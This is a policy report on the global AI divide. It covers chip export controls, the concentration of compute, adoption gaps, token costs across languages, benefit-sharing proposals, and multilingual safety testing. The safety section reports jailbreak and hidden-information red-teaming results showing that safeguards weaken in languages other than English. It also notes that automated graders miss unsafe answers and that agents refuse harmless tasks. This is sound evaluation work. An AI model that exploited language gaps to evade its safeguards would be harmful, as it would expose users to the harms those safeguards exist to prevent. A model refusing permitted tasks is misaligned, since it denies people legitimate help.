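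| Recipient | Position for advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | Licence needed anywhere in the world |
| Buyers in about 40 countries already under destination controls | Licence needed |
| Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence newly needed, except for American-headquartered companies, subject to reporting |
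| Buyers in the United Arab Emirates | Licence needed, except in deals that involve only preapproved entities |
| Data centres anywhere that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies in the first row | Licence needed |
| Most other buyers, including those in India, Nigeria and Kenya | No licence needed because of their location |

Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) gives the figure of about 40 countries, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the terms for the Emirates. Most countries in Africa, Latin America and South Asia face neither a national cap nor a general licence requirement. The exceptions are mainly the embargoed countries and those in the 2023 groups.

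The data-centre threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. If a data centre won't disclose customer information, the bureau will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Kenyan data centre may therefore have to prove who its customers are, although Kenya isn't on any list.

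Operators have reason to feel misled. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing power as a service was not subject to its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the bureau now maintains the 2023 rule already prohibited providing this service to Chinese companies. A Malaysian company that built a data centre based on the earlier advice could need a licence for its main business.

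In the five newly listed countries, the exemption for American companies makes owning chips harder than renting them. Hendrichs told CNA that the rule would hit telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want their own chips, but would affect those that rent from an American cloud provider less. He expects months of delay for new projects. A university in Jakarta could still rent chips, but it would depend on the provider.

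A rule published in the Federal Register in 2026 sets conditions under which the United States may license some chips even to China. One condition limits shipments of a product there to half of what American customers receive. Brazil may reasonably ask why its buyers now need licences too, especially since most of the reported diversion went through Southeast Asia.

The bureau will judge applications for the five countries case by case. It will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau also threatens import restrictions or stricter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion, and it can add countries to the list.

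Indonesia's government has said it is open to technical talks, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*. M Habib Abiyan Dzakwan, a researcher in Jakarta, wants the government to find out how many AI chips the country imports, who uses them and in which data centres. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Such records could help honest buyers get licences, but if the governments shared them, Washington would also get a much clearer view of both countries' AI industries.

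## 2023 to 2026: who has the computing power, the models and the users

Most countries would have few advanced AI chips even without export controls, because the chips are expensive and few local customers could pay to use them. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. AI use is spread far more widely than computing power. Microsoft estimates that 16.2 percent of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI tools in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 28.8 percent in the Global North (Infobae, *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar*, 2026).

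### Which countries have AI chips for rent

News articles often say that only 32 countries host data centres for AI. The number comes from a census by researchers at Oxford University, who first described their method in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024). Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, and customers choose a region when they rent a chip. The researchers checked the companies' websites to see which regions offered AI chips, and whether the chips were good enough to train advanced models or only to run them.

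A 2023 pilot study covered six cloud companies. It found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, but not every region offers AI chips. Lehdonvirta told TIME that he and his colleagues had set out to find where AI is located. They found the chips in only 30 countries, and called places with none for hire "compute deserts". A later round covered nine companies and found the chips in 32 countries, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a chart based on the same research, shows 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training.

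The census has some important limits:

- It covers large public clouds. The nine companies hold about 70 percent of the market, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, so a country could have a local provider or a university cluster and still not appear.
- It counts regions, not chips. A region with a few hundred older chips counts as much as one with tens of thousands of new ones.
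- It records where the chips are, not who uses them. The Decoder concludes that more than 150 nations have virtually no access to the computing power needed for training, but a researcher in Accra can rent chips in Frankfurt if she has the money.

The census is therefore better evidence about control than about access. A follow-up paper, *AI Compute Sovereignty* by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, examines who owns the data centres as well as where they are. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the United States, China and a handful of European countries count as sovereign if the test is that domestic companies run the data centres on their territory. Fewer countries qualify if the chips must also come from a domestic supplier. Voronoi puts the American share of AI chips at over 95 percent, and only the United States and China have suppliers of their own.

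### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

GZERO Media also reports that the United States and China together control 90 percent of the world's computing power. This figure probably comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large AI computing clusters that found about 75 percent of their performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. A slide in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, gives the same split, citing Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve (2026), however, warns that the Chinese data cover only verified systems and should be read as a lower bound.

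The study measured where clusters are located and notes that many can be used remotely, so describing its result as a measure of "control" is a loose interpretation. Other ways of counting give quite different shares.

| What is counted | United States | China | Both | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, by location (2025) | 75% | 15% | 90% | Misses clusters that nobody could verify, especially in China |
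| AI chips added since 2022, by location (October 2026) | 72% | About 10% | 82% | Infers locations from customs and production data |
| AI chips, by owner (end of 2025) | At least 71% | Just over 5% | At least 76% | Leaves out smuggled chips; the American figure covers five companies |
| Public cloud hubs, by operator (2025) | 66% | 30% | 95% | Counts hubs, not chips |

The last row uses the Oxford count of 87 American, 39 Chinese and 6 European hubs. The ownership figures for the five largest American cloud owners come from Epoch AI, and those for China come from its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

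The 82 percent figure is the best of these estimates of where computing power is located, because it is the newest and doesn't depend on outsiders finding each cluster. The Chinese part is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and its median of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. Adding the median to the ownership figure would raise China's share from 5 percent to 7 or 8 percent. This would still be far less than the cluster study found, so the popular figure probably overstates China's position and understates the United States' lead.

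The rest of the world has very little AI computing power. India has 1.6 percent of the global total, according to a Hindi-language explainer on AI's chips and electricity from the news outlet ABP Live. Per person, the United States has nearly 200 times as much as India.

Another common claim is that Africa and Latin America together have less than 3 percent of global computing capacity. A column in South Africa's Mail & Guardian gives this figure without a source, and The National's *How emerging economies are changing the AI race* (2026) gives a similar one for the Global South without China and India. The claim probably comes from a World Bank report on the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Middle-income countries other than China and India hosted 3 percent of those machines and only 1 percent of their capacity, though they have 48 percent of the world's people.

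But the list of supercomputers is a poor measure of AI computing power. High-income countries hold 97 percent of the listed capacity, and China and India together hold at most 2 percent, far below any serious estimate for China alone. The list seems to omit most of the large Chinese systems, and it wasn't designed to count the clusters that AI companies build for themselves.

### How many people use AI

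Microsoft publishes the most regular figures on AI use by country. The table draws on its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), and on Infobae's account of the next quarter's report. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
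| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

None of these figures supports the Mail & Guardian column's claim that people in the North use AI at "more than double" the southern rate. The claim probably comes from Microsoft's 2025 *AI Diffusion Report*, which described use in the North as "roughly twice" that in the South. Even that was rounded up generously, because the shares at the time were about 23 and 13 percent, according to the newsletter Market Insyte Digest.

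Microsoft describes the divide as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio between the North's rate of use and the South's has hardly changed. Between the second half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, use grew by 17 percent in the North and 15 percent in the South. If the South's rate kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it would take about four years to reach the North's mid-2026 rate.

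Average rates of AI use hide large differences between countries. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate in the second quarter of 2026, at 73.3 percent, followed by Singapore at 64.3 percent. The United States, which has most of the world's AI chips, was at 33 percent, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %*. Rates were below 10 percent in some of the least developed countries in Africa and Asia, according to Microsoft's 2025 report. A country doesn't have to build AI to use it widely, although the Emirates and Singapore are both rich and small.

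Microsoft's estimates are useful for trends but less reliable for any one country. Al Bayan reports that Microsoft adjusts them for internet access, population, and the market shares of devices and operating systems, so errors are likely to be larger where most people go online with a cheap phone. Accounts also differ on who counts as a user. Infobae describes a user as anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI tool during the period, whereas Il Sole 24 Ore's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa* (2026) gives a minimum of 90 minutes of use a month. Under Infobae's definition, someone who asked a single question counts the same as someone who uses AI all day.

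People in the North mostly use AI to look for information and recommendations, while learning and acquiring new skills stand out as uses in the South. Users in the South, though fewer, could therefore gain a good deal if what they learn is correct.

### What keeps people from using AI

**Connectivity and skills.** The first obstacle is getting online. Assuming that 66 percent of people in the South and 90 percent in the North are online, matching the North's level would raise the South's rate of AI use from 16 to about 22 percent if new internet users took up AI as often as existing ones. That would close nearly half of the gap in AI use. The estimate is probably too high, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and to have had less schooling.

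In Zambia, about 12 percent of working-age people used AI in Microsoft's 2025 data, but the rate was 34 percent among those with internet access, according to a summary by Resultsense (2025). Africa has a lot of room to grow, since only 37 percent of its people are online, compared with 67 percent worldwide, as Okolo and Raji report from UN data.

Internet access doesn't help people much if they can't read well or use basic software. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 70 percent of children in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a simple text by age 10. Voice services may help some of them as adults, but only in languages that the models handle well.

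**Language and training data.** Countries where low-resource languages (those with little digital text for a model to learn from) dominate, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less even after Microsoft adjusts for income and internet access. Resultsense puts the difference at 20 percent. Swahili, for example, has about 500 times less digital content than German, although the two have similar numbers of speakers. Models were right about 80 percent of the time in English but less than 55 percent in Yoruba, which gives the language's roughly 50 million speakers less reason to use them.

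**Fit with existing work.** Even a connected user may find little use for a good model. *Closing the Adoption Gap* (Kapur and Rosenberg, 2026), a report from the American think tank New America, draws on interviews, surveys and case studies from the Global South. It concludes that adoption depends more on whether a system fits local institutions and ways of working than on how capable the model is. It also finds that adoption gaps compound for people who are already excluded, particularly women.

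Case studies can show why AI projects fail, but not how much each cause matters across countries. They also tend to come from places where somebody has tried to use AI, so they may understate a more basic obstacle, the lack of an internet connection. Rethink Priorities' *Enabling AI for Good* lists 60 possible barriers to socially useful AI projects in low- and middle-income countries, based partly on 13 expert interviews. With so many possible barriers, removing one will often leave a project blocked by another.

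### What keeps countries from building AI capacity

The order of obstacles is different for a country that wants its own data centres. The largest is usually the cost of capital, because most of the money goes on chips.

*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, models trade in computing power among 85 countries to examine whether developing countries with cheap electricity could sell AI computing abroad. Several could produce it at low cost, but few would win many customers. Chips have a world price, so total production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent between countries. Slightly worse financing, unstable regulation or a lack of trust can cancel out the advantage of cheap power.

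Suppose a data centre buys a $30,000 chip and pays for it over four years. At 5 percent interest it pays about $8,460 a year, and at 15 percent about $10,510, which is 24 percent more. That difference is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest production costs in Lokshin's model. Many developing countries borrow at rates much closer to 15 percent than to 5 percent.

Lokshin concludes that institutional credibility matters more than electricity prices. A bank that wants to process customer data abroad needs to know that courts will enforce a contract and that the next government won't change the rules. But the paper relies on a model calibrated to a market in which a few countries already have most of the customers. It also deals with exports, whereas a government that wants capacity for its own hospitals may accept higher costs and doesn't need to persuade foreigners to trust it.

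Reliable power is still necessary. ABP Live reports that the Indian government's economic survey lists electricity, water and finance as possible constraints on AI infrastructure. These are concerns even in India, where Google, Amazon and Microsoft have announced more than $67.5 billion in investment. A smaller country with frequent outages would also have to pay for generators, and could lose an expensive training run if they failed.

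**Cloud location.** Cloud companies mostly build where they expect paying customers, so a small market may never get data centres with AI chips. The extra distance to a foreign data centre adds a fraction of a second to a text chat, which most users will hardly notice, but the delay matters more for live speech. Relying on a foreign data centre can also rule out a service if the law requires health or tax records to stay in the country.

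**Talent.** Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 percent of top-tier AI researchers move abroad. This figure covers rich and poor countries alike, but poor countries have fewer researchers to lose. Researchers leave partly because there is so little computing power at home. The NZ Herald reports that countries without it are limited in their scientific work, the growth of young companies and their ability to keep talent.

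The shortage of engineers and weak demand for computing power make each other worse. Without engineers, few companies develop services that need AI chips. A data centre then has too few customers to repay its loans, and the next group of engineers has another reason to leave. Even so, Okolo and Raji list Bangalore, Kuala Lumpur, Johannesburg, São Paulo and Lagos among the emerging centres of AI talent. All are large cities with an existing technology or business sector, which suggests that demand has to exist before talent will stay.

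Governments could try to break this circle by paying for data centres themselves. The economist David Grigorian warns in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Center for Global Development, 2026) that many can't afford to. Public debt is already high in much of the developing world, and governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policy poorly. A loan guarantee for a data centre, for example, may cost nothing in the budget until the operator goes bankrupt. He would rather have governments improve their own administration and create conditions in which businesses can use AI well.

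This is sensible advice for a country that would otherwise borrow to buy chips that lose much of their value within a few years. It is also consistent with New America's finding that fit matters more than capability. But it depends on companies being able to keep buying good AI services from abroad, which foreign suppliers and governments could prevent. A modest amount of shared capacity, perhaps with neighbouring countries, could be worth some extra cost as insurance.

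### Why some languages cost more

Two customers who both have a good connection and a bank card can still pay very different prices for the same work, because developers usually charge by the token. Tokens are short pieces of text, and a program called a tokenizer splits text into them before the model processes it.

The tokenizer's list of tokens is built from a large sample of text, and sequences of characters that appear often in the sample become single tokens. About half of the open web is in English, so a common English word is often one token. An Amharic word may be split into several, because the sample contained too little Amharic for longer sequences to be included. The script can increase the count further, because a tokenizer with no better match uses the bytes in which the text is stored. The standard way of storing text uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Hindi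 or Amharic character.

Suppose a health ministry runs an advice service that answers a million queries a month. Each query has 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output in English, and the developer charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

| | Tokens a month in English | Cost in English | Cost at three times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1,000 million | $4,000 | $12,000 |
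| Output | 500 million | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | 1,500 million | $14,000 | $42,000 |

The ministry would pay an extra $336,000 a year to give the same advice in the other language. It could save some of this by keeping its standing instructions to the model in English. If these made up 800 of the 1,000 input tokens, the monthly bill would fall from $42,000 to $35,600. Most of the extra cost would remain, because output is more expensive than input and citizens need the answers in their own language.

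Answers that need more tokens also take longer to appear, because a model writes one token at a time. Models can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so a patient's history that fits in English might not fit in Amharic. Users also pay for wrong answers. If Yoruba needed three times as many tokens as English, and the model were right 55 percent of the time instead of 80, each correct answer would cost more than four times as much.

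Three times is an assumption, and the real ratio depends heavily on the tokenizer. When OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024, it published token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages, with its old tokenizer and its new one:

| Language | Old tokenizer | Ratio to English | New tokenizer | Ratio to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 1.0 | 24 | 1.0 |
| Hindi | 90 | 3.3 | 31 | 1.3 |
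| Telugu | 159 | 5.9 | 45 | 1.9 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 5.4 | 33 | 1.4 |

A developer can therefore remove most of the penalty. For Hindi, the factor of three was about right before 2024 but too high afterwards. However, the test used only one greeting, and OpenAI chose the languages, none of which was an indigenous language of sub-Saharan Africa. The counts are also more than two years old and are weak evidence about other developers' models, so a buyer in 2026 should run a few hundred typical local queries through each model before signing a contract.

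### Will the gap close by itself?

There is a reasonable argument that access to advanced AI will spread to poorer countries. Mobile phones did so without much help from governments, and Microsoft describes AI as the fastest-adopted technology in history. Smaller models are also getting much better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Small models run on cheaper hardware, so good performance should reach people who could not have paid for it a year or two earlier.

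The National, an Emirati newspaper, adds that most countries need only to use AI in public services, not to build advanced models. Its best example is Bhashini, an Indian translation service that handles more than 300 million translations a month in 35 languages. A pensioner in Odisha can use it to file a complaint in Odia rather than Hindi.

Whether this argument works depends on what kind of access is meant.

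**Basic use.** The optimists are probably right about people who are already online. A free chatbot costs a connected user almost nothing, and use has grown almost as fast, proportionally, in the South as in the North. The North will also run out of new users first, and the gap should then begin to shrink. But cheaper AI doesn't help people without electricity or an internet connection, and Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. The Indian government launched Bhashini and designed it for public services, so it is not a good example of market forces. Private companies have much less reason to serve a language whose speakers have little to spend.

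**Use of the best models.** Falling prices help less here. Developers usually charge the same dollar price everywhere, so a $14,000 monthly bill might equal one engineer's salary in San Francisco or a whole team's in Lagos. A general price cut also doesn't reduce the language penalty. If prices halved, the ministry's bill would fall from $42,000 to $21,000 and the English bill from $14,000 to $7,000, so the ministry would still pay three times as much.

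The price of a fixed level of performance falls fastest, so poorer users tend to get last year's capabilities at an affordable price while richer users move on to the newest model. This is good enough for many purposes. A farmer who wants a form translated, for example, loses little by waiting a year. But a bank whose attackers have the newest model could lose a lot, as could a company that competes directly with firms in rich countries. Microsoft's figures don't measure this gap because they count users of any generative AI tool.

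The evidence shows fairly clearly that ownership of AI computing power is becoming more concentrated. The five largest American cloud owners held 63 percent of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The United States accounts for 72 percent of the capacity added worldwide since 2022 and about 78 percent of that added in the first half of 2026, according to ABP Live's report on Epoch AI's data. The price of a given amount of computing fell over this period, and the companies with the most money responded by buying more of it.

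GZERO Media cites an estimate that the number of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025. India could expand its data centres from about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 10 gigawatts in 2030, a nearly sevenfold increase in five years. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing power has multiplied by 3.3 each year since 2022, or almost elevenfold every two years. Comparing the two somewhat understates India's growth, because each new generation of chips does more work per watt. Even so, unless worldwide growth slows, India would need to expand much faster than planned to keep its share at 1.6 percent.

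Europe's position suggests that money alone won't solve this soon. GZERO Media cites an estimate that independence in cloud computing and AI could cost Europe nearly $600 billion over ten years. Few governments in the Global Majority could afford even a small part of that, and many of their citizens would gain more from a cheaper phone connection. The consequences of leaving the building gap open are harder to measure because they depend on how suppliers behave. Lehdonvirta compares future producers of computing power to oil-producing countries, whose control of a critical resource has given them outsized influence over everyone who needs it.

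## 2023 to 2026: model safeguards tested across languages and countries

In late 2023, researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-4 was less safe in languages with little training data. Government institutes began studying the question about a year later, and the United Nations panel later reached the same finding about models. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) lists two early studies from 2024: XSafety, which measured harmful responses in ten languages, and work by Deng and colleagues, who found weaknesses in models' protections outside English.

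### Why protections weaken outside English

**Safety training.** After a model's general training, its developer trains it further on examples of dangerous requests and suitable answers. Most of these examples are in English, and the developer relies on the model to treat the same request in Hausa the same way. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit that covers Hausa, Swahili and French, concludes from earlier experiments that this training carries over unevenly. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, also acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in languages with little digital text.

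The filters on a model's inputs and outputs are also trained on labelled examples, so they have the same weakness. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which the accuracy of English-centred filters fell sharply when testers fully adapted the requests to African languages.

People have to read a model's answers to find where its training failed, and a company that can easily hire English readers may struggle to find people who read Khmer. Officials at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) think developers often have too little regional data to tune chatbots properly, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026).

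A model's poor command of a language can also limit the harm it does, because incoherent answers are of little use to a criminal. The danger is probably greatest in languages in which a model performs well but has had little safety training. If so, a developer that improves a model's Yoruba without improving its safety training in Yoruba could make the model more dangerous.

### What the joint tests found

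The largest tests come from a network of ten government bodies, which called itself the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. It has published three joint exercises. The first was a small pilot in November 2024. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which tested ordinary chat. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested agents, or models that can use tools to act for a user, for example by sending a payment.

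| | Chat test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | One larger closed model and one smaller open-weight model, both unnamed |
| Full test set per language | 699 prompts | 156 tasks |
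| Responses that people judged acceptable, on average | 85% and 74% | 46% and 23% |
| Is English safer? | Usually, by a modest margin | For one model only |

In the chat test, every language came within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. On privacy, English did 8 points worse than the best other language with one model and 14 points worse with the other.

Protection was weakest against jailbreaking, or attempts to make a model ignore its rules. At least one model responded acceptably only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, so weak protection is a problem in rich countries as well as poor ones. Korea's institute also compared the model's answers to individual prompts in Korean and English. The answers differed in substance in 127 cases, and the attack succeeded only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in 29.

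Results also depend heavily on the model. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 points within a single category of harm. A ministry in Nairobi would therefore learn more from testing the models it is considering in Kiswahili than from knowing that protections are usually weaker outside English.

The agent results are harder to interpret because the testers also marked an agent as failing when it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete one. In English, about 30 percent of harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. A pass rate of 46 percent therefore doesn't mean the agent did something harmful in the other 54 percent of cases.

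*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports a smaller but cleaner comparison, which tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on the same 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3 percent) across the other five languages. The rate ranged from 6.7 percent in Tagalog to 10.7 percent in Swahili and Bengali, with Hindi and Yoruba in between. With only 75 attempts in English, the true English rate could be as high as about 4 percent, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

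### Singapore's regional exercises

IMDA has also run two exercises with institutions across Asia. For the first, in late 2024, it brought 54 experts from nine countries to Singapore to look for cultural bias in four models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), reviewers confirmed 1,335 biased responses, 69.4 percent of them in regional languages. That percentage doesn't show how often attempts to elicit bias succeeded in those languages. IMDA also cautions that the testers' language skills affected it; a Vietnamese linguist, for example, may notice more bias in Vietnamese.

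In the second exercise, in January 2026, more than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to make simulated applications reveal hidden information, in English and in one regional language per country. IMDA (2026) reports actual success rates for four categories of attempts. Attempts in regional languages succeeded more often in three categories (59 percent against 48 percent in English, 53 against 22, and 47 against 46) and less often in the fourth (26 against 38).

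GovInsider's summary that the applications were "far more secure" in English therefore fits only one category well. The testers also faced the same seven challenges in both languages, so practice in one language could have helped them in the other.

Together, these tests are good evidence that protections are often weaker outside English, but they don't support a single figure for how much weaker. Most of the named models are small or date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

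### How an evaluation can mislead

Most multilingual tests translate English questions, often by machine. A bad translation can turn a dangerous request into a harmless or meaningless one, which makes the model look safer than it is. The network had native speakers check its translations, but Vij and colleagues still conclude that literal translation isn't enough. Canada's institute found that machine translation into Cantonese kept switching to Mandarin.

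A translation error can break a safety test of an AI agent. In some cases, translators changed a name in the task but not in the software tool the agent had to use, so the tool could fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

**Automated graders.** Reading thousands of answers is expensive, so testers often use another model to grade them. Japan's results show how much this can distort a score. Human reviewers found 81 of one model's 400 Japanese answers unacceptable, but the automated grader caught only 41 of those. The grader's results put the model's safety rate at 90 percent, compared with 80 percent from the human reviewers.

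In Kiswahili, a grader failed to recognise a refusal that began with the words for "Sorry, I can't". In the agent test, graders and human reviewers disagreed in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the grader and the language. They disagreed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The developer of one of the two graders lists only English as a supported language. Graders were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human reviewers, so a tester can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount.

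Human reviewers also make mistakes, and most languages had only a few reviewers. In the chat test, reviewers could see the automated grader's verdict, which may have influenced their own. The network kept the verdicts separate in the agent test.

A test can't detect a kind of harm that its designers left out. Before Singapore's first exercise, experts from each country started from a standard English-language test and chose the kinds of bias that mattered most in their country. The Indian team added caste, which wasn't among the nine shared categories. A model could score perfectly on those nine and still give demeaning answers about Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy.

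A test can also include a "harm" that isn't one locally. The chat test included a question about copying a T.S. Eliot poem, but his copyright in Canada expired in 2016, so Canadian reviewers had nothing to object to.

### Who can run the tests

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded what every network member did in the three exercises. Kenya is the only member from Africa, and no member is from Latin America or South Asia. Singapore is in Southeast Asia, but it is rich and led or co-led all three exercises.

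| Country | Who tests | Documented role |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | AI Safety Institute | Network member; reviewed Kiswahili answers and wrote ten fraud tasks, with no record of running a model |
| India | Indian Institute of Technology Madras | Both Singapore exercises |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam | Universities and public agencies | Both Singapore exercises |
| Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, Philippines | Universities and public bodies | Singapore's 2026 exercise |
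| Uganda, South Africa | Sunbird AI, Lelapa AI and South African universities | Their own tests in African languages |

The network had no Indian member when it tested Hindi and Telugu, but this is little evidence of what India can do at home. According to IMDA, the Indian government's IndiaAI programme was considering its own exercise in languages beyond Hindi. A place in a Singapore exercise also provides only modest capacity, since the 2026 testing lasted three hours and took place on the organisers' platform.

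Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record that it has its own computing power. The reports on the second and third exercises list the same four Kenyans as authors, compared with about 12 people from Singapore in each, though the institute may employ more people than are listed. Okolo and Raji count 13 African countries with an AI strategy or a draft policy by July 2025, which means many more governments have a plan for AI than have a team that tests it.

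Kenya's role grew from reviewing answers in the first exercise to writing new tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud in the second. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Kenya has no documented right to run the tasks again, for example when a bank in Nairobi adopts a newer model.

Adan and colleagues describe this as a gap in control as well as in resources. They are cautious about the cause because Canada, a rich country, has no record of running models either, and both countries may have chosen their roles. Reports may also leave out some of the participants' work.

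The paper also examines 12 evaluation projects concerned with Africa. Teams that designed a test but depended on others for computers or model access never had more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, since the paper counts the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. For example, the African research community Masakhane tested OpenAI's models in six African languages with free credits from OpenAI, and several co-authors worked for the company. The team published its results independently, but OpenAI could have ended its access.

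None of the 12 projects reports having had access to a model before its release or to the inner workings of a closed model. The models the network has named were also already public. Testers who start after release can warn users but cannot influence the decision to release. Access can also end, as it did for foreign evaluators in June 2026.

Testing a model can cost far less than building one. Sunbird AI's study of speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu used about 20 hours on advanced chips, which would cost around $60 at an assumed $3 an hour. Testing a large model for dangerous abilities would cost much more. But for a Swahili advice service, dependable access to the model and skilled people to read its answers are probably harder to secure than money for computing.

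The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) finds that African languages outside FLORES-200, a translation test set for about 200 languages, still need foundational support before researchers can add them to safety tests. Tigré, spoken in Eritrea, is one of these languages.

### Should access wait for local tests?

A good English score doesn't guarantee a safe service in another language, which partly supports the view that a company or government that spreads AI without local testing exports risk. Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank, had a chatbot meant only to explain staff benefits. In a Singapore testing programme, the chatbot answered a question in Thai by naming particular shares, which an employee could have taken as investment advice. An English-only test could easily have missed this response.

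The argument against waiting is that delay also leads to deaths and lost income. A clinic with no doctor may do better with an imperfect AI adviser than with none, and a trader who waits a year for a translation tool loses the sales it would have brought in that year. If the tested service is late, many people may instead use a general chatbot that nobody has tested in their language.

Whether testing justifies a delay depends on how long it takes and how much harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose a health service would prevent ten deaths a month, and testing it first takes two months. The delay leads to 20 deaths that the service would have prevented. If the test has a one in ten chance of finding a serious fault, it is worth the wait only if that fault would otherwise have killed more than 200 people before anyone noticed. If the test takes two weeks, the delay leads to about five preventable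 deaths and the threshold falls to 50.

Few services would meet the first threshold, so a general rule that access must wait for full local testing would probably do more harm than good. But the harm from waiting is also a reason to build local testing capacity, because a trained team with model access can finish in weeks, while a country without one has to wait for someone else to run the tests. A small pilot reduces that harm further, since a few clinics can benefit from the service while local staff check its answers.

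The case for delaying a model's release is stronger when faults are hard to notice or impossible to reverse, as they can be once a developer has published the model's weights. A model that could help with a cyberattack also endangers people who never use it, including people in other countries. Developers should pay to test such models in many languages before release, because the people most exposed to a failure often have no institute that could find it.

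## 2020 to 2026: proposals to share computing power, model access and income

One of the earliest detailed plans for benefit sharing covered only company profits. Later plans added computing power and access to models, and by 2026 governments and development banks had announced funds worth tens of billions of dollars. Public evidence of actual spending is much more limited.

### A promise to share extreme profits

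*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. Companies would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits. The donation would work like an income tax with brackets that depend on the size of the world economy.

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
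|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

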